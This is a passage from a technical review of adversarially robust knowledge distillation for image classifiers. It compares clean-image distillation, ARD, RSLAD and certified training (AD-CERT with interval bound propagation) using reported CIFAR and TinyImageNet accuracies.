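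By then the late teacher had fitted its training images so closely that its logit gaps on them were similar to an ordinary network's, though the gaps on test images stayed small. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs for training images, and a late teacher's predictions on those are close to hard labels. The same may have happened to the WideResNet teachers, since a WideResNet has more capacity to fit its training set, but Goldblum and colleagues did not check. Related effects appear when the student is trained on attacked images. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) got more robust students from teachers whose training they stopped early, and Lee and Chung link unstable students to very confident teachers.

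On CIFAR-100, a student distilled from a WideResNet with 28.36% robust accuracy had only 1.30% robust accuracy itself. But its clean accuracy was 25.54%, against 59.9% for the teacher, so it had failed to copy the teacher even on unperturbed images. The experiment therefore can't show how robust a student that copied the teacher well would be.

Data augmentation raised the MobileNetV2 student's result on CIFAR-10 from 32.05% to 38.21%. The random crops and mirror images gave the student more points at which to match the teacher. Adding images perturbed to fool the teacher raised the result only slightly further, to 38.33%. Perturbing images to fool the student, as ARD does, works much better.

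### A small share of hard labels

Standard distillation mixes in the true label, and Goldblum and colleagues tested what that does to the student of the robust ResNet-18.

| Weight on the hard label | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 1% | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 5% | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 10% | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 50% | 92.14% | 2.73% |

A weight of 5% reduces robustness by three quarters. This is surprising because at a temperature of 1 that weight would barely change the target, raising the probability for cat in the earlier photograph example from 0.60 to 0.62. These students trained at a temperature of 30, where the two terms balance differently, and the paper describes the trade-off but doesn't explain it.

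The teacher has 76.54% clean accuracy on test images, so it probably misclassifies many training images too. A student that copies it faithfully copies those mistakes. The clean accuracies again suggest that with even a small hard-label term, the student learns to classify most of those images correctly as its robustness disappears.

This sensitivity explains an apparent disagreement. Goldblum and colleagues report that clean images can transfer much of a teacher's robustness, while Maroto and colleagues write that clean distillation does not seem to transfer it. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, also report that standard distillation fails, but they gave the hard label half the weight. Their MobileNetV2 student of a TRADES WideResNet had 92.56% clean accuracy and 5.97% under PGD-20, in line with the bottom rows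 of the table. On ImageNet, with a much smaller perturbation limit of 0.003 and 40-step PGD, a robust ResNet-50 kept 59.4% accuracy, its ResNet-18 student kept 1.5%, and a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher kept 2.0%.

Shao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect failure. Two networks can give the same output at x while their outputs change at different rates as x moves, and an attacker exploits the rate of change. Shao and colleagues therefore added a loss term that matches the student's input gradients to the teacher's. Their argument is correct for a single image, but matching the teacher on many varied images may still constrain the student's behaviour between them, which would be consistent with the benefit from augmentation.

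### Is the transferred robustness real?

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, tried to reproduce the clean-image result and concluded that it came from gradient masking. They trained a ResNet-50 student without hard labels at a temperature of 30, and limited perturbations to an L2 norm of 1.0. The student looked fairly robust when they attacked its ordinary outputs. When they divided its logits by 30 before the attack, its accuracy fell to 20.89% with one teacher and 2.83% with another, although the teachers kept 47.67% and 51.15% under PGD-20.

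The lower figures are correct for these students, because dividing all the logits by 30 never changes which class ranks first, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. But Vaishnavi and colleagues trained their teachers at a temperature of 30 too. As with defensive distillation, this encourages a network to inflate its logits, and a student that matches the teacher would copy the inflated scale. Goldblum and colleagues, by contrast, describe ordinary adversarial training for their teachers.

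There is better evidence that masking doesn't account for the original result. The MobileNetV2 student still reached 35.44% when trained at a temperature of 1, where no rescaling takes place, and between 38.2% and 38.7% at temperatures from 10 to 100. Seguin and colleagues distilled a robust ResNet-18 without any temperature and used a stronger test, the first two attacks in AutoAttack, including one that rescaling does not affect. Their student's accuracy under these attacks was 30.4%, compared with 41.5% for its teacher. They also ran the full AutoAttack on a few models and got similar results.

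### Editing the teacher's logits

Some robustness therefore transfers through the teacher's outputs on clean images. To find out which part of the outputs transfers it, Seguin and colleagues altered the teacher's logits and trained a new student on each altered version. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, and the teacher came from epoch 40. They averaged the teacher's logits for each CIFAR-10 image over several batches and augmentations, so that every image had one fixed target. The students matched these logits directly, which transferred more robustness than matching probabilities.

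The first edit kept the k largest logits for each image and randomly shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. With k = 1, the student still received the teacher's predicted class and its confidence, but the other classes were in random order. The second edit started from that version and corrected the teacher's mistakes by swapping the logits of the predicted and true classes for the 19.6% of training images the teacher had misclassified. The third edit took the robust teacher's logit values and assigned them to classes in the order that an ordinary, non-robust network ranked them.

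The accuracies in the table are measured, but the example logits are invented. They are for a cat photograph that the robust teacher mistakes for a dog. The ordinary network ranks the classes for this photograph as cat, truck, dog, deer.

| Target | Example logits (cat, dog, deer, truck) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (3, 4, 1, 0) | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit kept, the rest shuffled | (0, 4, 3, 1) | 77.6% | 13.3% |
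| The same, with mistakes corrected | (4, 0, 3, 1) | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Hybrid | (4, 1, 0, 3) | 87.86% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the lower logits cuts robustness from 30.4% to 13.3%. Keeping the top three brings it back to almost 80% of the unedited figure, and keeping the top seven brings it to about 99%. All these versions keep the teacher's top class, even when it is wrong, so the difference must come from the values and order of the lower classes' logits. This is the clearest evidence that a robust teacher's wrong-class logits matter.

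The remaining 13.3% could have come from the teacher's confidence on each image or from its mistakes. Correcting the mistakes while keeping the confidence values reduced robust accuracy to 0.1%, so confidence alone contributes almost no robustness. Seguin and colleagues conclude that the mistakes carry information about how classes relate. If a robust network mistakes a cat for a dog, the image presumably resembles a dog in ways that small perturbations cannot erase.

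Vaishnavi and colleagues offer another explanation, building on the theory that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. A robust network avoids relying on these patterns and misclassifies some images as a result. Training the student on corrected labels for those images may force it to use the fragile patterns, since nothing else separates the images from the wrong class. The corrected labels, rather than the loss of information, would then cause the damage. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both would account for why even a small hard-label term does harm.

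The hybrid shows that robustness doesn't depend only on the size of the logits or the gaps between them, since it keeps all the robust teacher's values. It is weaker evidence about the order of the wrong classes. The hybrid also removes most of the robust teacher's mistakes, because an ordinary network gets far more images right, and that alone may be enough to bring accuracy down to zero.

Uniform label smoothing lacks this information because it always puts the true class first and treats the wrong classes alike. Its targets most resemble the corrected version, which gave 0.1%, and smoothing on its own also collapsed under strong attacks. Seguin and colleagues hoped to find a simple change to standard training that would reproduce robust logits, but concluded that one was unlikely to exist.

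Their comparison of the networks also supports this. For each class, they ranked the images by how confident a network was. A robust and an ordinary network ranked 11.8% of images very differently, while two robust networks did so for only about 1.1%. Images with similar logits in a robust network also tended to share colours and shapes, even across classes, whereas in an ordinary network they mostly shared a class.

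Soft labels with realistic class similarities are not enough to make a network robust. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) fine-tuned networks on soft labels that reflect how people classify each image. These labels roughly halved the networks' cross-entropy under attack, but accuracy under a strong attack was still only 1%, against 0% with standard labels. Evidently, either human similarity judgments differ from a robust network's class similarities, or the labels have to cover more than the fine-tuning set to have an effect.

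### What skipping the attack saves

Skipping the attack saves most of the training time. On one graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues needed 5.13 hours to distil a WideResNet onto MobileNetV2 with clean images and 41.09 hours to train the same small network adversarially. For a ResNet-18, Seguin and colleagues report 3.83 hours for distillation, 18 for adversarial training and 1.66 for ordinary training.

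These times exclude the adversarial training of the teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that this adds little time per student when one teacher is used for many students, as might happen in a company that regularly updates its models. For a single student, distillation saves time only if a suitable teacher already exists.

Distilling on clean images only achieves this saving but makes the student considerably less robust. The adversarially trained MobileNetV2 had 46.90% accuracy under PGD-20 and 80.50% on clean images. The best clean-image student was 8.7 points less accurate under attack and 3.6 points less accurate on clean images. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the student was 25 points less accurate under attack.

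Faster attacks further weaken the case for using only clean images. Goldblum and colleagues also tested Fast-ARD, which uses one backward pass to update both the perturbation and the student's weights. It repeats each batch several times and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. With four repeats, it took 5.15 hours, practically the same as clean distillation. From the TRADES WideResNet, it produced a student with 83.51% clean accuracy and 37.07% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 21.69% under PGD-20 for clean distillation from the same teacher. They say this beats their best clean-image student, but their tables show that student slightly ahead under PGD-20, at 38.21%, with much lower clean accuracy.

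Adversarial training without a teacher has also become faster. Vaishnavi and colleagues cut the training time for a ResNet-50 from about 30 hours to just over three by using lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter training schedule. Its robust accuracy, under a stronger version of PGD at the 8/255 limit, rose from 48.38% to 50.47%. Maroto and colleagues report that training with a fast one-step attack takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training, compared with eight times for seven-step PGD. With these reductions, there is little practical reason to leave the attack out.

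## ARD: matching the teacher's clean prediction on the student's perturbed input

Goldblum and colleagues designed adversarially robust distillation (ARD) for the teachers and datasets on which clean-image distillation fails. The student still copies the teacher's prediction on the clean image, T(x), but its own input is a perturbed image x'.

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S^{\tau}(x)\big)\Big]$$

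$$\text{where}\quad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S^{\tau}(x')\big)$$

The second term in the brackets is an ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and α divides the weight between the two terms. Goldblum and colleagues set α to 1 in most experiments, which removes the classification loss. The true label y then affects training only through the search for x'.

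### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of clean images, randomly cropped and mirrored. A PGD attack then perturbs each image x into x', using only the student's gradients to increase its cross-entropy with the true label. The attack takes ten steps of 2/255 from a random start, within the usual 8/255 limit. Training then divides both networks' logits by τ and updates the student's weights to bring its prediction on x' closer to the teacher's clean prediction T(x), while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

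On CIFAR-10, ARD used a temperature of τ = 30, which changes the update considerably. In the earlier cat example, the teacher's probabilities for cat, dog, deer and truck were (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02), and the student's on x' were (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). At τ = 30 these become (0.263, 0.257, 0.246, 0.235) and (0.258, 0.254, 0.248, 0.239). The factor τ² scales the small differences back up, and the gradient on the student's logits is (−0.13, −0.08, +0.08, +0.14). At τ = 1 it was (−0.10, 0.00, +0.07, +0.03), so the higher temperature moves the largest component from cat to truck, the least likely class.

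An implementation can compute the teacher's logits for the clean images once, before training starts, and store them. With random crops and mirroring, the stored logits have to cover every version of an image that the student might see. Storing them saves substantial computation when the teacher is large. One pass through a WideResNet-34-10 takes about 13.3 billion multiply-add operations, roughly 70 times the 187 million for MobileNetV2. In Goldblum and colleagues' measurements, ARD took practically the same time as ordinary adversarial training of the same student.

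### Results

All the students in this table are MobileNetV2 networks, and the weight α is 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARD from the TRADES WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
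| CIFAR-10 | ARD from the robust ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, no teacher | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARD from a robust WideResNet, α = 0.93 | 55.47% | 27.64% |

On CIFAR-10, ARD beats adversarial training on both measures, and ARD with α = 0.95 also beats TRADES on both. On CIFAR-100, the student comes within one percentage point of its teacher's 28.36%, whereas distilling from a robust WideResNet on clean images produced a student with 1.30%.

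The choice of teacher hardly affects robustness here. The TRADES WideResNet is twelve points more robust than the ResNet-18, yet their ARD students differ by only 0.2 points. When the students were trained on clean images only, the WideResNet's student was more than sixteen points less robust than the ResNet-18's. The ResNet-18's ARD student is also almost six points more robust than its teacher (44.46%), and students also surpass their teachers when the two share an architecture. A student that only copied its teacher could not surpass it, so some of the robustness must come from the attack in the training loop.

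Longer attacks barely change the CIFAR-10 result. The student distilled from the WideResNet had 49.98% accuracy against 1,000 PGD steps and 50.30% against 100 random restarts, compared with 46.51% and 46.79% for the adversarially trained network. The label-smoothed networks of the same period lost most of their apparent robustness in tests like these.

ARD's advantage is smaller under AutoAttack. Zi and colleagues retrained the methods on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher. Their MobileNetV2 students reached 46.32% AutoAttack accuracy with adversarial training, 47.17% with TRADES and 48.34% with ARD. Their ResNet-18 students reached 45.83%, 49.23% and 49.19%, respectively, so ARD did no better there than TRADES, which needs no teacher.

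The CIFAR-100 gain looks less reliable. Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained MobileNetV2 reached 28.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD, above the 22.80% of Goldblum and colleagues' baseline and slightly above the original ARD student. Zi and colleagues' ARD student, which had a larger teacher, gained only 0.8 points over adversarial training under AutoAttack. The original gain of almost five points is therefore probably due in part to a weak baseline, although a ResNet-18 gained 3.9 points in the later tests.

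### The weight on the clean image

Lowering α gives more weight to classifying clean images correctly. Goldblum and colleagues varied it for the student of the TRADES WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Weight on the hard label (1 − α) | PGD-20 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.42% | 82.63% |
| 5% | 46.28% | 84.70% |
| 10% | 41.16% | 86.58% |
| 30% | 25.18% | 90.57% |
| 50% | 13.09% | 83.00% |

Putting a 5% weight on the hard label lowers robustness by about four points. In clean-image distillation from the ResNet-18, the same weight lowered it by almost 29. The drop is probably smaller in ARD because the hard label applies only to x, while the KL term still trains the student's output on x' to match the teacher's prediction on x. The clean accuracy in the last row doesn't follow the trend, and the paper does not explain why.

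Weakening the training attack has much the same effect as lowering α. With four attack steps instead of ten and α = 1, the student reached 84.28% accuracy on clean images and 46.49% under PGD-20, almost the same as with α = 0.95. Goldblum and colleagues recommend using fewer attack steps to gain clean accuracy because it also shortens training.

Values of α from different datasets are not directly comparable. Zi and colleagues point out in their code notes that PyTorch's default KL function averages over the classes. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so its KL term is ten times smaller for the same divergence. The ARD code has this problem too, so with its α of 0.93 on CIFAR-100, the hard label has much more influence than you would expect from that value.

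Temperature matters less. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.77% to 50.42% across five temperatures from 1 to 50. The published result uses τ = 30, the best of the five, where ARD led adversarial training by 3.5 points. At the other four temperatures, its lead was between 1.9 and 2.7 points.

### The variants that Goldblum and colleagues rejected

Goldblum and colleagues also tried several changes to the loss but reported the results without numbers. Replacing T(x) with the teacher's prediction on the perturbed image, T(x'), lowered both clean and robust accuracy. This change also prevents the teacher's logits from being stored in advance. Choosing x' to maximise KL divergence instead of cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robustness.

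"Adversarially Robust Distillation" reports that adding a cross-entropy term between the true label and S(x') harmed robustness, and calls the term redundant. The gradient formula for soft labels suggests why. At τ = 1, the combined gradient is the same as for a single target between T(x) and the hard label, so the extra term just moves the target towards the hard label. Adding a KL term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robustness.

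Later methods nevertheless revived most of these ideas. RSLAD uses KL in the search and on clean images. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 300 epochs and found that changing only ARD's search to KL raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.70% to 50.35% and clean accuracy from 84.40% to 84.70%. This contradicts the earlier finding, but the gain is small, and without figures from Goldblum and colleagues it is hard to tell how much the two results differ. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, 2023) introduced AdaAD, which uses T(x') as the target and searches for the image on which teacher and student disagree most.

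There is some evidence that T(x') might be a poor target. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) reports that, as training proceeds, the teacher becomes less accurate on images perturbed to fool the student, because these attacks become harder. A target computed from x' therefore gets worse, whereas T(x) stays the same.

### ARD with a teacher that is not robust

ARD trains the student to match the teacher's prediction on the clean input x at every point within ε of x. An ordinary network's prediction on clean inputs is usually correct, so Goldblum and colleagues also tried ARD with teachers trained without adversarial examples. A MobileNetV2 student of an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 44.61% accuracy under PGD-20 and 84.18% on clean inputs. A student of an ordinary WideResNet reached 42.51% under PGD-20.

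With the earlier experiments on clean images, this covers all four combinations for a ResNet-18 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies under PGD-20.

| Student's training images | Ordinary teacher | Robust teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% | 38.21% |
| Perturbed (ARD) | 44.61% | 50.22% |

Either the attack or a robust teacher can provide most of the robustness on its own, though the attack provides more. When training includes the attack, switching from an ordinary teacher to a robust one adds 5.6 points. Compared with adversarial training on hard labels, which reaches 46.90%, an ordinary teacher's soft labels lower robustness by about two points and a robust teacher's raise it by about three.

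Melis and colleagues found that perturbing the student's input during distillation had an even larger effect on robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their teacher and student were both seven-layer convolutional networks, and the teacher had 42.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A student distilled on clean images reached 0.52%, while one trained on x' with the same target T(x) reached 41.64%.

### Joining the KL term to a provable bound

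All these accuracies count images on which an attack failed, and a better attack might succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verification program proves that no perturbation within the limit changes the network's correct prediction. Adversarially trained networks have very low certified accuracy because they are too hard to analyse. Melis and colleagues gave their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten images for their teachers.

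Their method, AD-CERT, adds a bound from interval bound propagation (IBP) to ARD's KL term. IBP replaces each input value with the range from that value minus ε to that value plus ε, then works out a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, and its inputs have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have

$$\mu_{\text{out}}=W\mu+b,\qquad r_{\text{out}}=|W|\,r$$

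where |W| contains the weights without their signs. For a ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. At the last layer, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the true class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

The ranges are safe but usually too wide, because IBP treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose two units each compute p − q, where p and q lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so each unit's output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer subtracts one unit from the other, the true result is always 0, but IBP allows anything from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors accumulate over the layers, so the network has to be trained to keep its ranges narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

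Melis and colleagues put the two parts together as

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\overline{S}(x)\big)$$

where S̄(x) contains the student's probabilities in the worst case that IBP allows, with the lowest score for the true class and the highest for all the others. The first part is ARD with α = 1 and τ = 1. The weight γ was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. After training, a slower and more precise verifier attempts a proof for each test image.

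The closest comparison is MTL-IBP, an earlier method that combines the same bound with ordinary adversarial training and so uses the hard label as its target on x'. The table also includes CC-Dist, the feature-matching method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The figures come from different tuning efforts. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

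| Dataset and limit | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |
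| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

AD-CERT certifies between 0.4 and 0.7 points more than MTL-IBP. In three training runs at 8/255, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points, while MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90. The gain is small, and three runs are few. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture, reaches 40.39% at 8/255, well ahead of all three methods.

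Training for provable robustness at 8/255 greatly reduces clean accuracy. The AD-CERT student classifies 53.69% of clean images correctly, against 73.55% for its teacher. However, its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, because its accuracy is 36.69% under AutoAttack and the verifier proves robustness on 35.84% of images.

It is still disputed whether matching probabilities or features works better. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and software on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT (probabilities) reached 65.20% and CC-Dist (features) 59.80%. But their CC-Dist result is almost five points below the published one, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The CC-Dist paper reports the opposite ranking, with 64.60% for features and 63.65% for a KL loss on logits. That KL loss used logits that already included the interval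 bounds, whereas AD-CERT keeps the bound separate from the distillation term.

The two papers' results do support giving the teacher the clean input, as Goldblum and colleagues did. Replacing T(x) with T(x') lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.85% to 35.03%, and computing the teacher's features on x' lowered CC-Dist's by about half a point. Using a non-robust teacher lowered certified accuracy by only half a point for AD-CERT at 8/255, but by two points for CC-Dist at 2/255, leaving CC-Dist below the same method with no teacher.

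*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) had earlier transferred a different kind of guarantee without using adversarial attacks. The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, and it holds with high probability. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on images with added Gaussian noise, which replaces ARD's search for x'.

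## RSLAD: replacing every hard label with a robust teacher's soft label

ARD uses the true label y in two places: the search for x' and, when α is below 1, the classification loss on clean images. Zi and colleagues replaced both with the teacher's clean prediction T(x). Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), trains the student with

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)\Big]$$

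$$\text{where}\quad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

One equation in the paper has S(x) instead of S(x') in the search. This must be a mistake, because S(x) doesn't change as the search moves x'. The paper's summary of the losses and the list in Lee and Chung both give the version above.

Zi and colleagues also fixed the temperature at 1, because they found that temperature scaling was unnecessary with robust soft labels. Since KL and soft-label cross-entropy have the same gradient when the target is fixed, minimizing the outer loss amounts to adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, with T(x) as the label for both.

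The weight α sets the balance between the loss terms for clean and perturbed images. As Zi and colleagues increased the weight on the perturbed term, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under PGD-20 rose quickly until the two terms had equal weight, then levelled off at about 55.9%. The best ratio was five to one in favour of the perturbed term. Goldblum and colleagues found that a clean KL term sharply reduced ARD's robustness, but they may have weighted it too heavily.

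The loss does not correct the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog, the adversarial search tries to lower the student's dog probability, and training then raises it again. The teacher in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, misclassifies about 15% of clean test images. Leaving such mistakes uncorrected may do less harm than it seems to. When Seguin and colleagues corrected them in clean-image distillation, the student lost nearly all its robustness.

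### TRADES as a network that teaches itself

RSLAD is easiest to understand as a modified TRADES. If T(x) replaces y in the cross-entropy term of TRADES and replaces S(x) as the target in its KL term, the result is the RSLAD loss, apart from a constant. The ratio α/(1−α) then corresponds to the TRADES weight β, and the best ratio, five, is within the range that people use for β.

In TRADES, S(x) is both a prediction and a target, so the network can reduce the KL term either by making its prediction on x' more like the one on x, or by making its prediction on x worse until it resembles the one on x'. RSLAD's target comes from a frozen teacher, so the student can reduce the term only by changing its prediction on x'. The search for x' also starts more easily than in TRADES, because its gradient at the clean image is generally zero only if the student already matches the teacher.

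Zi and colleagues argue that self-distillation explains much of the success of TRADES. In their account, robustness increases with the amount of distillation, from none in ordinary adversarial training, to self-distillation in TRADES, to distillation from a stronger network in ARD. The evidence is mixed. TRADES does beat adversarial training, but it also adds a clean loss and changes how adversarial examples are found, so soft labels may not account for all of the improvement. And under AutoAttack, their ResNet-18 trained with ARD was no more robust than the one trained with TRADES.

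Another of their experiments tests the idea more directly. They first trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, which gave 49.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, and then used it as the RSLAD teacher for a second ResNet-18. The student reached 50.75%. Training with TRADES for 300 epochs, as long as the student trained, gave only 49.50%. The much larger WideResNet-34-10 teacher raised the student's result to 51.49%. More than half of RSLAD's two-point advantage over TRADES was therefore available without a larger teacher. (Teachers larger still made the student slightly worse, an effect that Zi and colleagues call robust saturation.)

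### Results

The CIFAR-100 teacher was a WideResNet-70-16 with 30.03% accuracy under AutoAttack. The limit was 8/255 throughout.

| Dataset and student | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ARD | 83.93% | 54.20% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | ARD | 83.20% | 52.87% | 48.34% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | RSLAD | 83.40% | 54.78% | 50.17% |
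| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ARD | 60.64% | 30.30% | 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 57.74% | 31.90% | 26.70% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | ARD | 59.83% | 30.26% | 25.53% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | RSLAD | 58.97% | 31.36% | 26.12% |

RSLAD gains about two points of robust accuracy over ARD on CIFAR-10, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The tradeoff is worse on CIFAR-100, at least for the ResNet-18, which gains one point of robust accuracy but loses almost three points of clean accuracy.

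These comparisons slightly favour RSLAD, because it trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200. When ARD also trained for 300 epochs, it reached 49.70% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which reduces RSLAD's lead from 2.3 points to 1.8.

All the figures so far come from each network's best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest accuracy under PGD-20. The methods differ more at the end of training. After 300 epochs, RSLAD had 51.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, ARD 48.72%, TRADES 47.59% and ordinary adversarial training 40.99%. RSLAD had lost only 0.17 points since its best checkpoint, so it showed little robust overfitting with this teacher.

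Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the RSLAD student kept 57.90% accuracy, compared with 56.89% for ARD and 55.13% for TRADES. It also kept 64.11% on images that Zi and colleagues perturbed to fool a separate, adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its accuracy was higher on these images than under direct attack, which was not true of the label-smoothed network that Fu and colleagues tested.

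RSLAD also works with teachers that were not trained with TRADES. With one such teacher, the student reached 51.62%. Lee and Chung later tried 15 other robust teachers, and RSLAD beat ARD with every one, though AdaAD beat RSLAD.

### The search and the outer loss work better together

RSLAD changes both ARD's search for adversarial examples and its outer loss. Zi and colleagues tested the effect of each change by training four ResNet-18 students for 300 epochs each. The table gives the students' accuracy under AutoAttack.

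| Inner search | ARD's outer loss | RSLAD's outer loss |
|---|---|---|
| CE(y, S(x')), as in ARD | 49.70% | 49.94% |
| KL(T(x)‖S(x')), as in RSLAD | 50.35% | 51.49% |

Changing only the search adds 0.65 points and changing only the outer loss adds 0.24. Changing both adds 1.79, about twice the sum of the separate gains. A plausible reason is that the search is most useful when it finds the images with the highest outer loss, and the search loss and the outer loss match most closely in full RSLAD. Zi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

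The RSLAD paper concludes that the search matters more than the outer loss. That holds under AutoAttack, but under PGD-20 the new outer loss alone does slightly better (55.01%) than the new search alone (54.84%). Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

Combining the two changes also lowers clean accuracy, which is 83.38% in full RSLAD and between 84.40% and 84.70% with either change alone or neither. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The experiment also does not show which part of the new outer loss helps, because ARD and RSLAD differ in both their clean-image term and their recommended temperature.

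### Softness without robust content

Zi and colleagues tested whether a robust teacher's labels help merely because they are soft. They kept the RSLAD loss and the ResNet-18 student fixed and varied only the labels used for T(x), which came from label smoothing, a WideResNet-34-10 with standard training, or the robust WideResNet-34-10.

| Soft labels | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
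|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary network | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust network | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Training with robust labels scores 3.6 points higher than training with smoothed labels at the best checkpoint and 7.4 points higher at the last. Both kinds of label are soft, so softness alone cannot explain the difference.

In this comparison, the robust labels also almost prevented robust overfitting, while smoothing evidently did not. With smoothed labels, the student lost four points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, about as much as a network lost in 300 epochs of adversarial training on hard labels. Not every robust teacher prevents overfitting this well, since Lee and Chung found two whose RSLAD students lost five to seven points under PGD-20 by the end of training.

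Zi and colleagues' own figures don't support their stronger claim that smoothed labels cannot improve robustness. The student with smoothed labels reached 47.88%, while ordinary adversarial training reached 45.83% in its original 100 epochs and 44.73% in 300. The student also trained on clean images, so smoothing may not account for the whole difference, but there is no sign that it harmed robustness.

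The ordinary network's labels did harm. They gave 42.87%, even though they resemble hard labels in putting most of their probability on the true class.

Maroto and colleagues found a much smaller penalty. They ran RSLAD with ResNet-18s as both teacher and student, and trained the students for 50 epochs.

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 84.22% | 46.99% |
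| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 85.47% | 46.11% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, adjusted | 85.47% | 46.39% |
| Robust ResNet-18, adjusted | 82.60% | 47.31% |

The adjustments were to stop the teacher's training early and to mix some of the true label back into its predictions. With both teachers adjusted, the robust one gives a result only 0.9 points better than the ordinary one, compared with 8.6 points in the experiment by Zi and colleagues. It is also only 0.3 points better than adversarial training without a teacher. The difference between the two experiments is probably due partly to the teachers, since the robust WideResNet is considerably more robust than a ResNet-18. The length of training may explain some of the rest.

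Maroto and colleagues also question whether a student should train without any hard labels. In their tests, the student's clean accuracy rose with more weight on the true label, and its robustness rose with more weight on the teacher's prediction. They recommend roughly equal weights as a compromise. Removing every hard label makes sense for someone who cares mainly about robust accuracy.

### Softer labels for easy classes

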